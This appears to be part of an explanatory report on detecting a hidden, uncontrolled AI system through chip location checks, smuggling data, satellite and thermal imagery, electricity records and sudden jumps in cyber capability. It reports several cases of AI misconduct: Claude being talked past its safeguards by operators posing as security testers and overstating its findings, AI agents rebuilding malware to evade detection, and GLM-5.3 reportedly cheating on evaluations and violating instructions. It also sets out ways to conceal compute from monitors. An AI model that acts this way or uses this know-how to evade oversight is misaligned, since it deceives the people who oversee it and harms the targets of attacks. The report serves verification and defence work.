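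One method uses the speed of light to check where a chip is. Servers in known places send the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. If a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur were in Moscow, it could not answer a server in Malaysia quickly enough.

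Anyone who extracted the secret key could have a different device answer from the expected place, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about security features in chips generally. It finds that many of the necessary technologies have not been built or tested against serious attacks.

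Simple versions of location checks need less preparation. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional location software for its customers, but smugglers would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks for export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Such a requirement would cover new exports, but adding secure hardware to the millions of chips already sold would be difficult.

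Even a compulsory system would have trouble locating chips if the host kept its data center disconnected from the internet. The chips would stop replying, and the agency would know that some were missing but not where they were. Broken and stored chips also stop replying. Still, if ten thousand chips from the same buyer stopped replying in one month, that would be much better evidence than a gap in trade statistics, because the agency would have the chips' serial numbers and the buyer's name.

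### Purchases that look the same, and purchases that never appear

Secrecy is a poor guide to why chips were imported, because export controls force a sanctioned company to hide its purchases whatever it plans to do with them. Iraq similarly had to hide its order of aluminum tubes, even though they were for rockets. An analyst should expect ordinary smuggling to involve front companies, false labels and detours through third countries.

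The strength of an unexplained import as evidence also depends on the country. The likelihood ratio of eight in the earlier example is based on the assumption that 10 percent of ordinary countries would show a large secret purchase. In a busy transit country, smugglers might make such purchases almost every year, so the ratio would be close to one. In a poor country with few technology companies and no resale trade, the chance of such a purchase without a sheltered AI system might be only 1 percent, and the ratio would be 80.

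Openly run national AI projects can also look suspicious, because they may buy far more chips than local firms currently need in order to create an industry that does not exist yet. Nvidia calls this market "sovereign AI", and it made up 15 percent of the company's data-center revenue in 2025. According to Epoch AI, governments usually promote these projects while companies own them. Their sponsors normally announce them, so a large purchase that no ministry or company claims deserves more attention from an agency.

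Legal chip exports to China could hide a large supply of computing capacity for an uncontrolled AI system. In 2026 the United States adopted a rule that allows licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The think tank IFP estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, each with about the computing capacity of an H100. License applications would give US officials a record of the stated buyers, but not of how they used the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that, without rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, the US government cannot know how China is using its computing capacity.

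Some host states would show no unusual imports, because the government could use chips that local companies had bought legally, perhaps years before anyone was watching. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels since 2022, enough for four facilities of the largest size considered here. A more useful sign in such cases would be evidence that chips had been taken out of ordinary service, for example if a cloud company suddenly stopped accepting customers.

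A country that makes its own accelerators does not need to import them. At present this mostly applies to China, where Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance. One Huawei data center, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, so trade records for finished accelerators would not reveal it. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and US controls on foreign memory and other inputs limit its growth. Imports of those inputs might be worth watching instead of imports of finished accelerators.

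### Which facility sizes would stand out

Whether an import anomaly is noticeable depends on how it compares with normal smuggling. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimate that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. The judgments in the last column are estimates that assume the chips go to the host directly or through a route an agency can follow.

| H100-equivalents | Compared with known smuggling | Would the purchase stand out? |
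|---|---|---|
| 16 | Smaller than many single gray-market orders | No |
| 1,000 | Smaller than the ALX Solutions or Hao Global cases | Only in a country that imports almost no accelerators |
| 10,000 | About 2 percent of a year's flow to China | Probably in a small importer, but not in China or a transit country |
| 100,000 | About a fifth of a year's flow to China | Probably in most countries, but less clearly in China |

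A patient buyer could make these quantities harder to see. One gray-market dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. At 250 per order, a host could buy 10,000 H100s in 40 purchases spread over two years and several dealers. Gray-market prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so the servers might cost $390 million to $520 million instead of $260 million, which many governments could still afford.

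A hurried buyer would be easier to detect but would leave the agency less time to react. The $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China from Supermicro in April and May 2025 would amount to nearly 30,000 H100-equivalents, using the average value per H100-equivalent in that case. A host with finished buildings could have filled almost three facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents each in those two months. The public did not learn of the shipments until 2026.

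## Data-center construction, cooling and electricity use

A host could receive servers equivalent to 10,000 H100s within weeks, but building a data center to run them would normally take far longer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Foreign agencies can photograph the site during that time and look for its heat and electricity use once it is running.

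These methods work well on large projects that nobody is hiding, but poorly below about 10 megawatts. There is little public evidence on how well they work when a government is trying to conceal a site.

### Land, substations and generators

Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and then add the roof and cladding. They install substations and cooling equipment near the end. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters across, show the clearing and the new buildings. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify the equipment, and even sharper ones to count the small fans on a chiller.

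The early stages of construction reveal little about a building's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, but nothing in the image marked them as part of a data center. The images were more useful for checking Khazna's claims about its progress. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The frame was only nearing completion in August.

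Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the interior layout, which an analyst might use to estimate the number of server rows. Analysts can easily miss this opportunity, as they did at Al Kibar.

A substation converts high-voltage electricity from the grid to a voltage the site can use. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it is often inside a building. The size of a substation gives a rough idea of how much power it can supply. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, one substation was the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts. The utility's plans confirmed that the site would receive an additional 150 megawatts.

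A large substation is evidence of heavy electricity use, but many industries use as much electricity as a large data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives aluminum smelters and desalination plants as examples, and notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply such facilities. According to the paper, it is unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power through buried lines.

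Backup generators are more specific to data centers. They usually run on diesel and stand in rows of identical boxes beside the hall. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, which gives analysts a second estimate of its size. However, Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. US developers have to list their generators in air-quality permits, which many local governments publish. A host government would be unlikely to publish similar permits.

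Backup generators help rule out some ordinary explanations. A warehouse has loading bays and trucks along its walls instead of generators. A cryptocurrency mine can stop during a power cut, so its owner has less reason to pay for backup. But a host might also tolerate an occasional outage, so missing generators are not strong evidence against an AI site.

Some sites generate their own main power supply, usually with gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks. Aerial photographs of Colossus in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines, although local authorities had offered permits for only 15. The count required no disclosure from the owner. A host state could keep airplanes out of its airspace, but satellite images can also show the number of turbines.

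### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment is usually the most informative part of a data center seen from above, because it has to be large enough to remove the heat the chips release. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers have a few much larger ones. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and measures the fans. It then estimates each unit's capacity with a statistical model based on the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

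Two formulas convert the result into electrical power:

*Computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*Whole-facility power = computing power draw × peak overhead*

The first formula includes a division because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead in the second formula is the ratio, between 1.2 and 1.4, used earlier to estimate a facility's total demand.

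One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts of cooling by standard industry conversions.

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, so a site estimated at 10 megawatts could draw between 5 and 20. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Where it had another estimate for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. This comparison probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than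 it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

The error range also applies only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Its researchers could tell that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a mistake that only doubled the figure.

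Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, another Musk data center in Memphis, draws 946 megawatts but has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which is almost 50 percent more computing capacity per megawatt. An agency that did not know which chips a secret site contained could make an error that large even with a perfect estimate of its power.

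Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study computing infrastructure, argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking AI computing because they do not show the number or type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show chips, but considers them useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. A rough estimate would often be enough for an agency looking for a sheltered AI, because a site estimated to have capacity for 600 copies of a large model would still be worrying if it could run only 300.

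### The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that agencies could detect most facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody were hiding them. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment starts to resemble that of ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common similar equipment is in US commercial buildings |
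|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers at 43 percent of buildings above 18,500 m², and 3 percent of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers at 3 percent of buildings, with 19 percent of all floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | At 43 percent of buildings, with 58 percent of all floor space |

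A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall cooling towers would be unusual for a building that small. A site with a tenth of that capacity could use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and ordinary air-conditioning equipment would be enough for one with a hundredth.

The contrast at 10 megawatts may be less clear than the table suggests. If a country had 500,000 smaller commercial buildings and 3 percent had cooling towers, analysts would have 15,000 to consider. Most would probably have small rooftop units rather than tall towers on the ground, but the 3 percent figure includes both. The towers at a 10-megawatt site might also be small, with only one or two fans, since each fan at the Omaha building handles about 15 megawatts.

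The direct evidence for the threshold comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that labels buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. In the sample that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

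Four cases are too few to show where detection starts to fail. A classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

The classifier's perfect score on sites above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many such sites were in the sample. If there were 30, a miss rate much above 10 percent would be unlikely. If there were 10, the classifier might still miss a quarter of large data centers. They also do not report how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. If it misclassified 1 percent of 100,000 factories, hospitals and warehouses, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check.

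Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Their claim that detection gets harder as sites shrink is much better supported than the exact threshold, because it follows from the cooling equipment as well as from Clymer's test.

Some larger sites may also escape notice. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. That many chips would probably draw more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

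### Recognizing a site and finding one

Clymer's test measured whether a program could recognize a data center in an image. But an agency would first have to find the right image, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with company announcements, news reports or permits. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report. Its researchers then searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew. They sometimes come across a data center by chance, as when they found Amazon and Microsoft buildings while looking for one of Meta's. A government sheltering an AI system would not announce the data center, so an agency would need another way to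 learn where to look.

As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. This is far more than the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July, but it is of little use for judging coverage of the smaller sites that matter most here. The 96 data centers listed in late November averaged about 157 megawatts of computing capacity, well above the largest facility size considered earlier. Epoch AI says it may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts.

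Commercial satellite images have revealed apparently secret construction before, including a field of missile silos that a researcher publicly identified in July 2021, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. A data center may be harder to identify because it can look much like a warehouse, whereas a silo field has many identical structures in a regular pattern.

Automated image searches might help analysts find suspected facilities. The Cipher Brief describes a system in which an analyst could type a description of a facility and have an AI model search images of the whole world for a match. It could also compare images from different years and flag subtle changes in how a building is used. Wide searches would then take less work, but analysts would still have to sort through false matches.

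### Thermal images

Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a thermal image can help show whether a finished building is operating. Ordinary photographs are much less useful, because little changes outside after construction ends except the number of parked cars. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center has started running.

A host would not let foreign drones near the site, so an agency would depend on satellites, whose resolution varies greatly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares two satellites. Landsat-8 has 100-meter thermal pixels, so a 2,000-square-meter hall would fill only a fifth of one pixel. SatVu's commercial satellite, HotSat-2, has 3.5-meter pixels, so the same hall would cover about 160 of them. SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on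 global data-centre expansion* that its images can confirm that a data center exists and operates as agreed. Because SatVu sells the images, this is a marketing claim and not an independent test.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that AI sites generally have distinctive thermal signatures. Their heat may distinguish them from warehouses, but foundries also give off a lot of heat, and cryptocurrency mines turn electricity into heat in the same way as AI data centers. Clouds can also block the view for long periods. Thermal images are therefore most useful for a building that other evidence has already singled out. For example, an agency would have good reason to investigate further if a supposedly empty warehouse were warm day and night.

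### Electricity records

A utility's records show how much electricity a customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use more during the day than at night, while a data center's demand is high and fairly steady. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use, on average, 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because some equipment is idle or under maintenance.

Several ordinary businesses have a similar pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten name smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the large ones. Cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, large hospitals and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration can resemble a 1-megawatt data center.

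Cryptocurrency mines are probably the closest match at larger sizes. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average mine could therefore draw about 75 megawatts, more than seven times as much as a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, and said this was probably an undercount. From their figures, Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between roughly 1,325 and 30,000 exceed 1 megawatt. An agency looking for one hidden site above 1 megawatt would have to distinguish it from thousands of ordinary ones, even with every utility's records.

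A foreign agency probably would not have a suspected host country's electricity records, because utilities would have to provide them and the host government could order its own not to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that electricity data is usually less sensitive than other intelligence, so countries that had signed an agreement could share it more easily. If a country refused, an agency would need to intercept the records or have a source inside the utility.

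A site could also generate its own electricity and never appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to conceal power use at a site of any size. But a larger site would need turbines with exhaust stacks and a steady supply of fuel, and satellites might photograph both.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with images, arguing that the two are independent and that a building that looks ordinary may still use an abnormal amount of power. This would help distinguish a data center from a warehouse, but would help less with a cryptocurrency mine, which also has heavy cooling and a flat load. The two kinds of evidence often fail on the same buildings, so an analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would be too confident.

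### Underground sites

Agencies can try to detect an underground data center by measuring vibration or noise from its fans and compressors, or electromagnetic emissions from its computers. Intelligence services call this geophysical measurement and signature intelligence. The sensors have to be close to the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe the method as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country.

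These measurements are most useful for underground sites, because images show only the surface. But many other installations, including working mines and water systems, also have fans, pumps and transformers, and a data center's operator can dampen its vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a site the sensors could detect.

An underground site has to get rid of heat. Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb 10 megawatts for long, so the operator would need to carry the heat away in air or water, and some part of that system would reach the surface. Construction also produces rubble and truck traffic, but neither would prove much by itself, as at Kumchang-ri and Qusayr.

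Teague and colleagues consider underground sites more practical than underwater ones for hiding computing, because technicians can reach the machines easily and the construction can pass for mining or civil engineering. They think a data center inside an ordinary industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff movements look normal. They say both kinds of site might be easier to detect than an underwater one after completion, but harder to notice during construction.

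### Underwater sites

An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, cooled by cold seawater and powered by a cable from shore. Teague and colleagues examined whether a government could use one to hide a large AI training run.

Existing underwater data centers are small. Microsoft's Project Natick placed 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, with a 240-kilowatt power supply. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs two capsules off Hainan, with about 400 servers each. Teague and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Such a site would need 75 to 100 capsules at 2 megawatts each, which is more power than any independently verified underwater capsule has used.

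Submarine cables already carry much more power than a seabed data center with 100,000 H100s would need, and seawater provides ample cooling. The main obstacle is maintenance. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Many repairs involve cleaning or reseating a cable by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A government could install many spare connections instead, but the project would cost more and take longer.

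Teague and colleagues then estimated whether the heat would be noticeable at the sea surface. They assumed the capsules released 200 megawatts into a current 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep. If the current moved faster than about 0.17 meters per second, it would warm by less than 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of sea temperature. Most open coastal waters have faster currents than that, so thermal satellites would probably miss the site. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer when only the top layer mixes.

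Underwater microphones would be slightly more effective. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the hum. It would probably have to be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the sound alone would not identify a data center. A single offshore wind turbine is louder than Teague and colleagues' highest estimate for the whole site. To identify the capsules, an agency would probably need sonar images from an underwater drone, and the host might detect the drone.

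An agency would have its best chance of detecting an undersea site during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large site needs. Agencies can track these ships by their transponder signals, and use radar satellites to find any that have switched them off. They can also watch the shipyards that can build pressure-resistant capsules. This monitoring would fail if the host had finished laying the cable before anyone was watching, or had disguised the cable-laying as ordinary commercial work.

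Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but less likely than sites on land. Their argument is strongest for training, which needs many chips working together and frequent repairs. A host that only wanted to run copies of an AI could leave failed servers unrepaired, and about 60 copies might fit in a single 1-megawatt capsule. But a modest building on land could hold the same servers and would attract little attention, so the host would have even less reason to put them under water.

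### What is known about deliberate concealment

The 10-megawatt threshold applies to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, since a determined operator could weaken most of the signs that reveal a large facility. Chips with no known owner could also fill several such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten still think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they describe their estimates for concealment as very uncertain.

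Specialists disagree about covert AI projects, which supports that caution. For a scenario about an international AI agreement, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing a covert national AI project might acquire. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of the group's team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Nobody has published a test in which analysts tried to find data centers that their owners had hidden.

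Most of the proposed counter-measures combine several methods. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers alongside physical detection, because someone who worked at the site could report it even if the building was well disguised. However, smaller facilities employ fewer people, so whistleblowing also becomes less effective as sites shrink.

Teague and colleagues propose that countries agree to host underwater microphones and allow drone surveys where underwater data centers are feasible. They argue that a government would attract suspicion if it rejected these measures or closed an area of sea without a clear reason. But a refusal would be weak evidence of a hidden data center, because many governments would refuse foreign sensors near their coasts simply to protect their navies. It might be more suspicious if the country had accepted similar inspections elsewhere.

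### What a found facility proves

An agency can be fairly confident that a building houses large-scale computing if images show data-center cooling and generators, and thermal images show that the building is warm around the clock. The agency can estimate the power draw and a rough maximum number of accelerators from the cooling equipment. It would still need other evidence, such as purchase records, to establish that the machines were AI accelerators rather than cryptocurrency miners.

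Observers cannot tell from heat and electricity use which model the machines are running or who directs it, and network traffic would probably not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the facility's internal network. Traffic leaving the building is modest and intermittent, and an operator can disconnect the training network from the internet.

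A government might also house an uncontrolled AI in a building that has other uses. If it gave the AI a tenth of the machines in a national data center, the cooling equipment, the heat and the electricity bill could all stay the same.

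## Sudden jumps in cyber and weapons capability

Even if satellites cannot detect a sheltered AI, other countries may notice the results once its host uses it. A small hacking service might start breaking into networks it could never breach before, or a weak arms industry might test a missile years earlier than expected.

A jump is performance above what would be expected from a state's known people, money and available tools. Hackers almost everywhere had better tools in 2026, so improvement over the previous year alone does not show a jump. An agency needs to write down a forecast before the event and compare the results with it, because analysts can usually find a reason afterward why they should have expected what happened.

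### How much AI adds to a hacking team

The best-documented case of a state's hackers relying on AI became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

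The operators chose each target. A framework they had built then split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. To get past its safety training, the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. According to a shorter summary from Anthropic, humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

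The 80 to 90 percent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much more the group achieved, and it leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that humans did it. He thinks the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

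Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's account gave no technical indicators and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders can already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often humans had to step in. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with partners. That may help defenders, but the public still cannot check the 80 to 90 percent figure, which Anthropic worked out from its own records of the group's activity.

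Even if the figure is right, GTG-1002 was not a jump in capability, because China could easily have assigned ten people to the work. The same campaign would have been much more surprising from a state with three known hackers.

### A forecast for a mid-sized state

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mid-sized state had about 40 skilled operators over the past three years, and that other countries traced 20 intrusions a year to them, or one for every two operators. The state has since hired ten more operators, so without better tools we would expect 25 intrusions next year.

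The agency then has to estimate how much the state would gain from the best model it could lawfully run. In late 2026 that was probably GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Hardware would not be much of an obstacle, since even a one-trillion-parameter model needs only 16 accelerators. GTG-1002 suggests that AI can multiply what each operator does, but Anthropic does not say how many operators there were. If the multiplier is between two and five, the forecast becomes 50 to 125 intrusions.

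On these numbers, 300 intrusions next year would be a jump, but 60 would not, even though 60 is three times the past average. An analyst who looked only at the past average would raise a false alarm at 60.

The multiplier is a guess and accounts for most of the forecast's uncertainty. The number of skilled operators may also be getting less useful as a predictor. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk users in how well they orchestrate AI rather than in their technical skill.

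The forecast also counts only detected intrusions. If a security company publishes a way to recognize the state's malware, the count could double without any change in the state's activity. AI can also lower the count by helping malware evade detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group linked to Russian espionage whose AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognized it.

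A separate forecast should cover how difficult the targets are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a joint test with CAISI, a US government center, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

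Zero Energy is a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The open-weight models of late 2026 would probably have failed too. If a state with few skilled hackers repeatedly broke into networks like this one, its lawful tools would not explain its success.

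That limit is only approximate, because a simulated network differs from a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Test scores can also mislead. Irregular, a security testing company, saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also violated instructions in separate evaluations.

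Forecasts of AI cyber capability go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so an agency using the November figure could have mistaken ordinary progress for a sudden jump.

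The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent gains are less surprising because they follow long-term trends. It points to researchers who, in early 2025, predicted largely correctly that scores on a programming test would rise from about 60 to 87 percent within roughly a year. But a trend in test scores does not show when a model will first manage a particular kind of attack. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "It was solved the first time we used it." An agency would do best to revise its forecast every few months and keep the old versions so it can see how often it has been wrong.

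### Signs of AI in an attack

An agency that sees a jump would then look for evidence that an AI carried out the attacks. Speed is the most obvious sign, but it is easy to overrate. Anthropic first wrote that the AI used by GTG-1002 had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which ordinary scanning software can easily match.

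Fast work on an unfamiliar system is better evidence than fast scanning, because it requires deciding how to use each finding, which a scanner cannot do. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, who went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

An AI can also attack many targets at once and adapt its method to each. Another criminal in the report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days after finding one technique that worked. But a large human team could do the same, and so could a small one if all the targets had the same flaw.

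Newly found software flaws might also be a sign that a state is using AI. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to examine network equipment, and one of its automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. But a state can also buy such flaws from brokers, and some attacks that seem to use newly found flaws may only exploit flaws revealed by public fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could use fixes published by Mozilla to attack Firefox before users received the update, for about $1,000 in computing.

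Working hours can indicate how closely people supervise an attack. GTG-1002 mostly operated from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, probably because humans had to approve each stage. The students' research system kept working while its owners were away. A campaign that never paused might have little human supervision, but shift workers or a simple script could produce the same pattern. An AI could also imitate another country's office hours.

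None of these features shows whose AI it is. The spies, students and criminals in Anthropic's report all used models from the same company. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators treated sophisticated attacks as a sign of state hackers for decades, and that Anthropic says this sign is no longer reliable. Stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model, also hide who is using it, because the activity appears to come from the customer.

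Anthropic connected GTG-1002 to China through the group's infrastructure, targets and habits, all of which are evidence about the people involved. A sheltered AI that worked with little supervision would leave fewer of these clues.

The developer's records are more useful. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the group ran its attacks through Anthropic's service. If a campaign looks automated and no major developer can find a matching account, the attackers may be running a model on machines that no developer monitors. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected Chinese state hackers to do this, and she suggested that GTG-1002 used Claude because it wanted attention. But the lack of a matching account would not show whether the attackers used a sheltered AI, a stolen model or a freely downloaded one, unless the attack contained something that identified a particular model.

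### How quickly ordinary hackers catch up

A sudden jump in cyber capability is good evidence only while ordinary hackers cannot get equally capable tools. That period is short. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

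GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. It performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as well on the simulated networks as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones", where it fell below a model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. Its real lag on long attacks could therefore be longer than the headline range.

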